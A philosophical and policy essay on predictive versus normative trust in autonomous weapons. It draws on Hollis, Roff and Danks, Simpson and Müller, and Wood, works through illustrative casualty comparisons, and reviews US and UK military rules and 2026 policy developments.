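# Predictive and normative trust in autonomous weapons

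## Autonomous weapons and the two kinds of trust

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Somebody still decides to switch it on, and usually where and for how long it may search, but nobody approves the individual strike. The people who launch such a weapon, fight beside it or live near its targets all depend on what it does. Philosophers, psychologists and armed forces have asked whether those people can trust it, but they have not always meant the same thing by "trust". A soldier who trusts a truck to start expects it to behave in a certain way, but when he trusts a comrade not to shoot a prisoner, he expects the comrade to act as he should. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns which kind of trust such a weapon requires and can merit.

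### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition covers any weapon, whatever it looks like, that once active attacks based on sensor readings and a target description people gave it beforehand. Anews, a Turkish news outlet that covered the Geneva arms talks of November 2026, noted that the operator may therefore not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when or where. A rifleman may doubt whether his rifle will fire, but he chooses the target himself.

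A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, even if it flies over the same ground with the same warhead, because a pilot chooses the target and fires. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who approves the attack. Artificial intelligence does not distinguish these systems from one another. Some autonomous weapons work without it, as Anews pointed out, though using it may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

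Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means, and one disagreement directly affects the arguments about trust. The broad definition requires only that a weapon find and attack targets unaided. In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff, a researcher on military technology, and Danks, a philosopher, also require it to recognise and respond to changes in context and to construct plans that reach beyond its immediate goal. They thought such machines would probably arrive in the near future. A munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it meets the broad definition but not theirs. An argument that the machines they describe are hard to trust may therefore not apply to this munition, and its good record would be little evidence that those machines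 can be trusted.

### A radar beside a school

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons, but states have yet to agree on a dedicated treaty. In November 2026 they gave their group of experts another two years to work on an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. The existing rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

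Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target to dive into. It is sent to destroy air-defence radars within a set area, and it finds one beside a school with children inside. The principle of distinction alone does not forbid the strike, because the radar is a military object and the munition is not aimed at the children. Suppose also that any reasonable officer looking at the scene would judge the likely deaths excessive for the sake of destroying one radar. Proportionality then forbids the strike, so the munition should not attack.

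A person who trusts the munition predictively expects it to strike radars, while a person who trusts it normatively expects it not to strike in this case. If it dives, it meets the predictive expectation but still kills the children.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, describes a close parallel, a system that capably and reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them without taking into account whether civilians are nearby. He adds that a system with a worse record of completed strikes could be more ethical, provided that it misses strikes because its designers built in features to limit civilian deaths. That system would rank lower on a count of radars destroyed. Wood concludes that it is a mistake to ask which of two weapons is "more trustworthy" as if there were a single scale. He also thinks the answer depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal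 drone deeply untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting another army might trust the same drone because it kills enemies so dependably. That seems right about what people would say, but the regular unit would still seem to need restraint, since proportionality binds it too and its area of operations will also contain schools.

### Reliance, and what trust adds to it

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the assumption that it will perform, whatever one feels or believes about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes this account from the philosopher Richard Holton, for whom relying on something means planning on the supposition that it will happen. People can rely on something despite doubting it, or because they have no choice. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, observes that circumstances can force reliance on someone, whereas trust involves a willingness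 to rely. An infantryman ordered forward on the assumption that the munition has disabled the radars relies on it even if he thinks it is junk. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, classes reliance as a way of acting and trust as an attitude. Watching soldiers use a machine therefore shows that they rely on it, but not whether they trust it.

According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Martin Hollis, a British philosopher, offered one way to classify the possibilities in *Trust within Reason* (1998). His predictive trust is reliance on something, whether a person or a machine, because one expects it to behave in a certain way. Wheeler (2008), a scholar of international politics, gives the examples of a patient who trusts a doctor not to poison him and a passenger who trusts a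 pilot to land safely. Pelligra's *Trusting in reason. Martin Hollis and the roots of plural rationality* adds the sunrise, an old alarm clock and a man of fixed habits.

Normative trust is reliance on an agent to act as it ought, taking into account those its action affects. Someone who lends a book or leaves a child with a teacher predicts what the other person will do, but also expects that person to recognise an obligation to do it.

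Hollis used a fable to explain why he thought prediction was too weak a basis for trust. Adam and Eve walk along a path lined with inns. Both would like to reach the last one, but each gets chances to stop when stopping suits that walker better than going on. Each can work out that the other will take such a chance, which gives each a reason to stop sooner, so the walk ends almost as soon as it starts. If Adam can only predict that Eve will do what benefits her, he cannot rely on her to go on when stopping would benefit her more. Neither walker has confidence that the other will keep an agreement when there is something to gain by breaking it.

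This reasoning does not carry over neatly to a munition, which seeks no profit and cannot be tempted. Forecasts about machines go wrong for other reasons, such as a fault or a situation the designers never thought of. So if predictive trust is not enough for an autonomous weapon, the reason must differ from Hollis's. It may be that, as in the school example, the act can be wrong even when the forecast is perfectly accurate.

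One objection to this distinction is that normative trust is just predictive trust with a longer list of things to predict. Holding back near schools is a behaviour, and engineers could test for it by putting a mock school on a range and counting how often the munition turns away. The objection has some force, and a munition that passed such a test would be better than one that had never faced it. But someone who trusts a comrade to act rightly doesn't rely on a list. She expects him to spare the school, and also the bread queue and the hospital tent that nobody mentioned in training, because she believes he understands why they matter. The main views of autonomous weapons differ partly on whether a long enough list could justify the same trust.

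### How to recognise normative trust

One mark of normative trust is that the trustee takes the truster into account. Faulkner uses the story of Immanuel Kant's daily walk, so punctual that his neighbours could rely on him to pass the window at eight as they would rely on a clock. They did not trust him to do it, because he did not walk for their sake. On Faulkner's view, a trustworthy act is appropriate and responds to the fact that somebody is depending on it. Other philosophers say that commitment distinguishes trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports Katherine Hawley's example of a person who depends on someone else for lunch. If the other person has made no commitment to provide it, this is only reliance. If the two regularly eat together and discuss the next day's plans, the person left without lunch may feel betrayed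 and expect an apology.

Annette Baier, whose work shaped the modern debate, held that people who trust can be let down or betrayed, while people who merely rely can only be disappointed. Someone whose alarm clock breaks, for example, may be disappointed but has not been betrayed.

Neither mark is infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, in the hope that their trust will make him more responsible. They have trusted him, but if he misuses it, disappointment may be a more fitting response than a sense of betrayal. Some theorists reject the distinction and say that trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. On that account, it is as appropriate to trust a munition with a good record as a comrade with one. Critics object that such theories don't try to separate trust from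 reliance. This is true, but a defender might answer that choosing weapons doesn't require separating them.

Nickel dissents from the other direction, arguing that people hold normative expectations of artefacts as well. His evidence is that people get angry at them. A bare forecast would not explain the anger. If I judged that the car would probably start and it does not, my judgement has not been contradicted, since likely things sometimes fail to happen, and the fitting response would be puzzlement. Having something at stake is not enough to explain the anger either, since a gambler who bet on heads has no grounds for anger at a coin that lands tails. Nickel argues that the angry driver feels entitled to a car that starts, because the car is *supposed* to start and that is what it is for. He also rejects the suggestion that the driver really trusts the manufacturer, because the driver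 relies on the ignition firing, and no employee of the company fires it.

The argument is persuasive about cars, but it shows less about the munition than it may seem to. Nickel's "supposed to" comes primarily from an artefact's function and need not express a moral obligation. He also aims to show only that the attitude exists, and leaves aside whether it is ultimately legitimate. This munition's function is to destroy radars, so on Nickel's account the commander may reasonably be angry with it for ignoring one. He may reasonably be angry with it over the school only if its makers built it to spare schools. If they did not, his complaint is with them or with himself.

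### Three vocabularies

Writers on military machines often draw a similar distinction between two kinds of trust without using Hollis's words. Roff and Danks, who argue that soldiers must understand why such a machine acts, call the lesser kind "thin" and the fuller kind "thick". Thin trust means finding something predictable and reliable in known contexts, and so knowing what it will do. Someone with thick trust also finds it interpretable and sensible in novel contexts, and so knows why it will act. Roff and Danks also call thick trust "interpersonal trust" and base it on an understanding of the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions.

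The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman approached trust through the words that ordinary people use. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes the development of their questionnaire on perceived trustworthiness. According to *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), a page in the HRI Scale Database, which catalogues scales for research on human-robot interaction, they began with 62 items and cut them to 32 and then to 16 for the 2021 version. Eight of the 16 items measure performance trust, with four on reliability (such as "predictable" and "consistent") and four on capability (such as "skilled" and "meticulous"). The other eight measure moral trust, with four on sincerity (such as "candid" and "genuine") and four on ethics (such as "principled" and "has integrity"). The database's reviewers noted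 that the 2021 publication did not report a test of the scale's validity or describe how the number of factors was chosen. Malle and Ullman have since moved from four dimensions to five.

| Who | Trust in how the thing behaves | The fuller kind | What the fuller kind adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollis | Predictive | Normative | An expectation that the trustee will do what is right |
| Roff and Danks | Predictability-based ("thin") | Interpersonal ("thick") | Knowledge of why the trustee acts |
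| Malle and Ullman | Performance (reliable, capable) | Moral (sincere, ethical) | A judgement that the trustee is honest and principled |

The entries within each column differ in meaning, and the worst mismatch is between Hollis's normative trust and Roff and Danks's interpersonal trust. Someone can know why an agent acts without expecting it to act rightly. If an artillery officer's men know him thoroughly, including his contempt for the people across the river, they can predict and explain what he will do in a situation none of them has met before, even when they expect him to shell a school. Roff and Danks put "sensible" beside "interpretable" in their description, but cruelty can also make sense to those who know its motives. Nor does expecting right conduct require much understanding of the individual, since people routinely trust strangers to behave decently.

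Understanding someone's reasons may even fall on the predictive side of Hollis's distinction. Roff and Danks say that soldiers need this understanding because battle keeps changing and training cannot cover every case. A soldier who knows how his comrade thinks can predict what the comrade will do in situations their training did not cover. These better predictions are very useful, but Hollis would ask whether the soldier also expects the comrade to honour an obligation.

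Malle and Ullman's two kinds of trust differ from Hollis's in smaller ways. Performance trust includes capability, which a munition can lack while being entirely predictable, for example if it always lands fifty metres short. Moral trust includes sincerity, which makes sense for a comrade but little sense for a munition that tells nobody anything, although one might ask it of the people who supply and deploy the weapon. More importantly, a questionnaire records what people think of a machine. Someone can accurately report their opinion by rating a munition highly on "principled" even if its software contains nothing about civilians.

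### Who has to trust the weapon

Philosophers commonly treat trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. At least four parties could trust the loitering munition, and they do not all need the same thing from it.

The soldier beside the weapon has his own life at stake. He needs it to find the enemy's radars and leave his own side's equipment alone, so the trust he needs is mostly predictive. The operator who launches it plans the next hour around what it will do, and is probably best placed to know how it usually behaves. The commander who authorises its use must also answer for whether the attack respects distinction and proportionality, without knowing in advance which radar it will find. He may trust it to destroy radars but not trust it at all to recognise a school, which gives him a reason to send it only where there are no schools.

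In Hollis's everyday examples, the person who trusts is also the one who stands to lose. If I lend you a book and you keep it, the loss is mine. But when the commander relies on the munition's restraint, he is mainly risking the lives of nearby civilians. If any of them trust the weapon normatively, they do so in the most direct sense, by counting on it to take *them* into account. Some philosophers hold that only people can earn that sort of trust, but civilians may have to rely on the weapon regardless. A mother who knows that such munitions are in the area, and sends her daughter to school because lessons are on and she has to work, acts on the assumption that they will hold back. She did not choose the weapon, and she is unlikely ever to see the test results that satisfied the commander.

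## The view that predictable behaviour is enough

On one view, predictive trust in an autonomous weapon is enough, provided that the weapon has a known error rate within known limits of use. Armed forces already depend on weapons that nobody thinks have motives. A mine explodes when something presses on it, a homing missile follows the kind of signal its designers chose, and a warship's close-in gun fires at anything that flies towards the ship fast enough. Sailors want to know what the gun fires at, how often it gets that wrong and where it is unsafe to stand, and on this view nobody needs to ask more about an autonomous weapon.

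On this view, the people who decide when and where to release the weapon make the moral judgement. A gunner who shells a trench line makes no new judgement while each shell is in the air, because he determined beforehand that only soldiers were there. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, suggests that the same may hold for an autonomous system that clears those trenches, if it operates only there and only for a short time. This view requires of the machine only what engineers could in principle measure, and it gives soldiers no reason to credit the machine with decency it lacks.

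Anti-personnel mines are a difficult case for this view. Few weapons behave more predictably, yet Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, point to the wide agreement, under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, that armies should not use them. A mine will predictably explode when someone sets it off, but that person may be a farmer, perhaps years after the soldiers who laid it have gone home. So even for equipment, predictable behaviour is not enough unless somebody can keep people it should not harm away from it for as long as it is live.

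### How much failure is tolerable

Simpson and Müller give the equipment view its most careful philosophical defence. They were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had imagined an autonomous aircraft bombing soldiers as they tried to surrender, and asked whom a court should try for the crime. He argued that neither the designer nor the commander could control what the aircraft did, and that nobody can punish a machine. He concluded that armies must not use weapons that will kill in this way when no one can be held responsible.

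Simpson and Müller start with the degree of reliability that an engineered system *ought* to have, rather than with blame, which they think is the wrong place to start. They call this the system's tolerance level, and every engineered system has one. People set it by weighing the system's value against the cost of making it safer, the harm its failures would do and who would suffer that harm. Simpson and Müller use a bridge as an example. If it collapses because a driver takes a 7-ton truck over it despite a posted limit of 5 tons, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

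For some products, a single case cannot show whether they are within tolerance. The malaria drug mefloquine is an example. Suppose it should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient hallucinating does not show that the drug has exceeded this limit, because that depends on how many others took it without hallucinating. By the same reasoning, neither one wrongful death nor a first month without any can prove whether a munition is defective.

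When the scheme is applied to weapons, governments set and enforce the tolerance level, engineers build weapons that meet it, and commanders use them only in approved conditions. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. Some deaths may still be nobody's fault. If the right tolerance were one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for that one death, although the victim had a right not to be attacked.

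Many readers will find this hard to accept, and Simpson and Müller devote much of their paper to whether any figure above zero could be fair to the people who bear the risk. Civilians in the enemy's country never agreed to that risk and seem to gain nothing from it, while the attacker's own soldiers stay safe at home. The paper compares this to a world in which only toads own cars, all the other animals walk, and somebody, usually a toad, is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian.

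Simpson and Müller reply that this objection uses the wrong baseline. The civilians are already living in a war, and human soldiers wrongly kill some of them. Similarly, a new dam might burst and drown villagers below it, but they are better off if it is likely to drown fewer of them than the river used to. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions, and the stricter one fixes the tolerance level. Civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes autonomous weapons than from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

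### A crew and a munition compared

To illustrate these conditions, suppose that an air force has to attack 1,000 radars, 800 in open country and 200 in towns, and can send either human crews or one of two types of loitering munition. Some of its own troops still die when it uses the munitions, because the enemy finds launch teams and a munition occasionally dives on a friendly radar.

| Per 1,000 attacks | Civilians wrongly killed | Own troops killed | All these deaths |
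|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Munition A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Munition B | 25 | 5 | 30 |

Someone who only wants fewer deaths would prefer either munition to the crews. Simpson and Müller would reject B, because five more civilians die so that ten more soldiers live. They acknowledge that some ethicists think an army may put its own soldiers' safety ahead of the other side's civilians, and that B might be permissible if those ethicists are right. Munition A meets their first condition but fails the second if engineers could fit a sensor that would cut its civilian deaths from 15 to 10.

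The totals can also hide greater danger to one group. Suppose munition A kills 4 civilians in its 800 attacks in open country, where crews would kill 12, but 11 in its 200 attacks in towns, where crews would kill 8. A is safer for civilians overall but more dangerous for townspeople. Simpson and Müller object to raising the risk to some people merely to lower it for others, so by their reasoning A should not be used in towns. If the air force uses A in open country and crews in towns, 12 civilians die, three fewer than with A alone. Assuming attackers face the same danger in both places, the air force loses 7 soldiers, two more than with A alone. In this example, restricting where A is used protects civilians better than using either A or crews everywhere.

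An error rate per strike is also not enough to show that a weapon meets Simpson and Müller's condition, which concerns the risk from a force's operations as a whole. An air force with cheap munitions and no pilots to lose may attack more often. If it made 2,000 attacks with munition A instead of 1,000 with crews, it would wrongly kill 30 civilians instead of 20, even though munition A wrongly kills fewer civilians per attack. Simpson and Müller also concede that such weapons may make going to war too easy, and they present their conditions as necessary for just use but do not claim that they are sufficient.

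Whether real weapons would do better than real crews is an empirical question, which Simpson and Müller call deep and difficult. They cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who expects machines to do better, and Noel Sharkey, who expects them to do worse. They are most confident about air-to-air combat, undersea warfare, space and nearly uninhabited land. They also thought it feasible that machines would soon pick out armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Even in these cases, someone has to measure the death rates, and establishing a rate of a few deaths per thousand attacks takes a great many trials.

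### Reliable for whom, and where

The table gives each weapon a single row, and Wood would object to that. He argues that engineers cannot rate even a rifle on a scale from 0 (never works) to 1 (never fails), even if the only question is how often it jams. The rifle may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, but jam more often in a temperate forest, more again in a swamp and most often in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour.

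Reliability also depends on the user. A marine who clears sand from a gun's breech may get better results in the desert than a novice gets in the laboratory. Wood also ties reliability to prediction, since people cannot call a system reliable if they cannot tell what it will do. Some people predict better than others, as when a dog's owner knows what it will do and a stranger does not. An autonomous weapon's performance depends too on how well people repair, arm and transport it and deal with enemy jamming. Its reliability is therefore best judged for a particular task and a particular user.

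Wood's argument is more convincing against a single score than against numbers in general. A tester could publish a table of failure rates for each setting and level of training, and Wood accepts that good testing produces such detailed findings. His argument matters more for the people who use the results. If skilled engineers operated a munition during its trials, the results are a rather poor guide to how it will perform with a tired conscript crew. A commander would then need to know the crew as well as the weapon before relying on the published rate.

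It also changes which comparisons are fair. Wood rejects direct comparisons between a machine's reliability and a person's, and would compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones. Simpson and Müller's first condition is already roughly this kind of comparison, since it compares two forces.

### What American and British policy requires

The US rules come close to the equipment view. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, updated a 2012 policy. It requires designers to build each weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The glossary does not define "appropriate". Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite the directive for a rule that a human must be "in the loop", when it contains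 no such rule. The judgement can come at the planning stage, as it does for the gunner and his trench.

The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must check hardware and software and run realistic trials that include a search for unexpected behaviour. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. After the first operational trials, developers must test any changes to the system, and somebody must watch for new conditions that call for more testing.

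Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects. Close-in guns fit that description. The directive does not cover mines.

The directive differs from Simpson and Müller on how much failure is tolerable. They want the risk to civilians to be as low as technology allows. The directive refers to minimising failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure for these levels, though it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A munition that could be made safer by sacrificing some mission effectiveness might therefore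 satisfy the directive and still fail Simpson and Müller's second condition.

It is harder to establish how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the update for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. In 2019, a spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review.

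In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. Still, the equipment view can hardly work without monitoring, because an error rate measured before deployment goes out of date as the enemy adapts.

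Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to an autonomous weapon only if the weapon uses AI. It turns the ministry's five ethical principles of 2022 into duties for the teams that buy and run such systems, and it requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for ensuring that those duties are carried out. One principle requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and another requires the people who deal with a system to have an appropriate understanding of it. The American directive similarly calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, so both governments require more than a low error rate.

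### The overdue revision

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon appears to have missed it. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on the Washington Post, described the revision as still under way after the September arms talks in Geneva. No revised text had come to light by early December, so its changes are unknown and the 2023 version remains the latest available.

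The memorandum requires the update to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit a general policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", which is close to the equipment view. Robustness is more demanding because it includes maintaining a level of performance *outside* the conditions the system was designed for. If the revised directive applied that definition strictly, a weapon that worked only within its approved limits would not meet it.

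Outside recommendations differ. Tan wants tighter definitions but no overhaul, while CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare and wants it in initial operation by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports a letter of 19 October in which the two officials in charge wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. This policy bases purchasing on predictive trust. Its effect on civilians depends on whether "performance" includes correctly holding fire.

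In Geneva, American and Russian delegates successfully pressed for changes to the draft international rules. According to Adevărul, the cuts included a requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely. The Pentagon's own testing rules do not depend on that draft, but the requirement was close to the minimum that supporters of the equipment view could ask for.

### When the predicted strike is wrong

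The main objection to the equipment view comes from cases like the radar beside the school, in which a weapon that strikes reliably does so when it should not. Wood discusses a missile that homes in on radio emissions. It locks onto the strongest source within its field of search and generally cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it in an area with both, it may destroy the civilian transmitter while behaving just as its testers predicted.

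Wood replies that the missile "predictably misbehaves" in such a case because someone has used it negligently, since its limits were known and the user should have kept it away from civilian transmitters. Simpson and Müller likewise blame soldiers for any killings that follow when they use a weapon outside its set conditions. The directive gives this reply some support, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows. The munition that dives on the radar beside the school has therefore failed by the Pentagon's own standard, even if it hits the radar. The directive also requires reviewers to check, before development begins, that the weapon's design and planned use together account for risks to people and things that are not targets.

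So the equipment view can count restraint as part of reliability, but somebody then has to judge in advance what harm would be excessive across a whole area and period. A commander may establish at dawn that a valley is empty, but if the munition is still circling at noon, a family may have driven in since. Short flights and small areas reduce this problem. They may nearly remove it at sea or in open desert, the kinds of places where Simpson and Müller thought such weapons most clearly acceptable. In a town, the commander might have to know every radar in the area and what stood beside each one before he could safely release the munition. By then he would practically have chosen the targets himself, so he would have little need for a weapon that selects targets.

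Limits on use also depend on the people who set them. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that operators directed the drone to the petrol station and its software then picked the target, apparently some propane tanks. If that account is right, the drone struck where its operators had sent it, and a tighter limit on its search area would not have prevented the deaths.

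A defender of the equipment view can fairly answer that the fault there lay with people, who were always the ones morally responsible on that view. But then somebody must still be able to trust those people normatively. A bridge inspector works for the public he protects and may well drive over the bridge himself, whereas the government that licenses a weapon works for its own citizens, and the civilians at risk mostly live in another country. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to the laws of war, but they do not explain how this would work when the offending state also sets the tolerance level.

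## The view that soldiers must understand why the machine acts

A weapon's error rate holds only for conditions like those of its trials. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) accept that soldiers can trust a rifle or a truck based on its error rate. They argue that a weapon that makes plans and adapts to its surroundings requires a deeper trust, and at the time they saw no way for soldiers to form it.

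### The argument step by step

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Trust that comes from prediction works only in contexts the soldier already knows.
2. War keeps supplying contexts that no training has covered.
3. A weapon that adapts to new contexts will not be strongly predictable in them.
4. Soldiers who depend on such a weapon therefore need interpersonal trust, based on knowing why it acts.
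5. Armies buy weapons, train with them and deploy them in ways that give soldiers no chance to gain that understanding.

Soldiers can predict how ordinary equipment will behave in unfamiliar conditions somewhat better than the first premise suggests. A mechanic who has never driven a truck at high altitude can still tell that the engine will lose power there, because she knows how engines burn fuel. Roff and Danks allow for this in their slides, where they call the "why" of ordinary weapons and vehicles purely mechanistic. Such predictions become difficult when a machine's workings are too complicated for the people near it to follow.

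Autonomous weapons face new contexts in war partly because the enemy creates them. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in the magazine Increment, Danks described how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign, even though nobody has touched the car's software. He expects an enemy to work hard to create such situations for a weapon, and thinks there will almost certainly be some way to trick it.

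The claim that an adaptive weapon must be unpredictable is easier to doubt. Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, argues that any truly autonomous system makes substantive decisions, so it can act differently than people expect. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human would have made. But someone could predict that AlphaGo would play well without predicting its individual moves. Similarly, a commander may not need to predict everything a weapon does. Danks imagines sending a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or what it will classify as hostile. It would be intolerable not to know whom the robot will shoot, but uncertainty about its path may do little harm. If engineers could fix what counts as a target while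 leaving the path open, this part of the argument would not refute the equipment view. That looks feasible when the targets are radars at sea, but much harder when the right decision depends on who is standing nearby.

In those cases, knowing why a weapon acts would help. Suppose that two munitions each turn away from all fifty mock schools on a test range. One checks its position against a map of protected buildings, and the other estimates how many people are near the radar. Despite their identical test records, a soldier who knows how each one decides can tell that the munition with the map will dive on a radar beside a bread queue, while the one that counts people probably won't. Danks argues more generally that it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation without knowing what it prioritises.

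Soldiers cannot easily learn why a machine acts by watching it. People work out one another's reasons because they think in roughly similar ways, but a machine may produce the same behaviour through a different process. When a ball rolls into the road, a human driver slows down in case a child is chasing it. Danks points out that a self-driving car might detect only an obstacle and swerve without slowing. A passenger who had watched that car avoid obstacles for a month might wrongly conclude that it was careful about children.

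Some soldiers share at least part of this view. In 2017, Gillis, a sergeant in the US Marine Corps, said that trust between soldiers involves genuine concern for one another's interests and shared suffering. He thought it was absolutely possible to trust a machine and gave the example of GPS, which has no such concern. But he also thought it was necessary to understand why something fails.

### Why more autonomy may bring less trust

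Roff and Danks conclude that the more autonomy a weapon has, the less soldiers can trust it, a result they call paradoxical. A weapon that plans for itself is less predictable than a truck, and soldiers cannot understand its reasons for acting as they understand a comrade's. They limit the claim to near-future weapons, so soldiers might trust later machines more if those machines were easier to understand.

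Roff and Danks's argument concerns how much trust soldiers can justify, but soldiers may feel much more. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts the argument with people's tendency to over-trust highly complex systems. If both are right, making a weapon more autonomous would reduce how much trust it deserves but not how much people place in it. American service members do not all seem so trusting, though. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that they generally question the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary.

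The claim also depends on what the weapon does autonomously. A munition that corrects its course for a crosswind adapts to its surroundings, which makes its landing point easier to predict. Danks prefers to ask which of a weapon's capabilities are autonomous instead of applying the word to the whole system. A British training card for defence project teams, *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, separates "predictable autonomy", which follows set rules, from "adaptive autonomy", which learns and changes its behaviour. It presents adaptive autonomy as the difficulty for Roff and Danks. But adaptation that only improves navigation need not make a weapon less trustworthy. The paradox is most convincing for autonomy that makes it harder to foresee what the weapon will attack.

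Danks says that in modern Western forces, whoever deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if it fails, so militaries themselves have a strong reason not to use one they don't really trust.

### Three routes to deeper trust

Roff and Danks suggest three ways to change military practice, and think that armies may need all of them.

One option is to give each unit a specialist handler, like the soldiers who work with animals. Only the handler would have to know the machine well. The others could trust the handler, whom they can understand as they understand anyone else. The main difficulty is staffing. Roff said in a Carnegie Council podcast that the Pentagon already struggled to find staff who could test autonomous systems, and asked how it would find such people for individual squads. She added that fixing such a system is an entirely different skill from being a Navy SEAL. She was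 talking about the technicians who maintain the machines, but a handler would need some of the same knowledge.

Cheap weapons make the shortage of handlers worse. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, as Roff described it, aimed to build hundreds or thousands of autonomous systems that forces could accept losing. If one handler could look after ten drones, a thousand drones would need a hundred handlers, and the army would have to replace those who were killed or moved to other posts. A unit with a single handler might have to stop using its drones if that handler were wounded.

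Another route is to train the whole unit with the machine, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions, so that soldiers see it fail before their lives depend on it. Brewer et al. studied something like this with a platoon from Fort Carson, Colorado, whose crews got to know robotic combat vehicles in simulation and then in the field. Over seven later engagements, average scores rose from 50 in the first to 100 in the fifth and sixth, then fell to 75 in the last. Training together evidently did not bring everyone to the same standard, since one of the four sets of scores totalled 299 while each of the others reached at least 600. Four sets are too few to show how much familiarity contributed, and these vehicles had human operators and gunners.

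Unit training also takes time on ranges, which Roff says are already hard to book and in need of modernising. Danks's own warning about the self-driving car applies to this training too. Soldiers who only watch a machine at boot camp may form a confident but mistaken idea of its reasons, so somebody has to explain to them how it decides.

The third route, a new process for developing and buying weapons, would partly provide that explanation. Roff and Danks want the process to ensure that everyone understands the systems and their uses. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues similarly propose that designers, testers and users establish a shared understanding of a system's goals and limits, and they would add scenario-based training. Danks considers a more radical version for cars, in which customers insist on machines with human-like psychological features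 so that people can interpret what the machines do. He says this would require novel algorithms and a massive change in research, which has made enormous gains by not requiring machines to work as people do.

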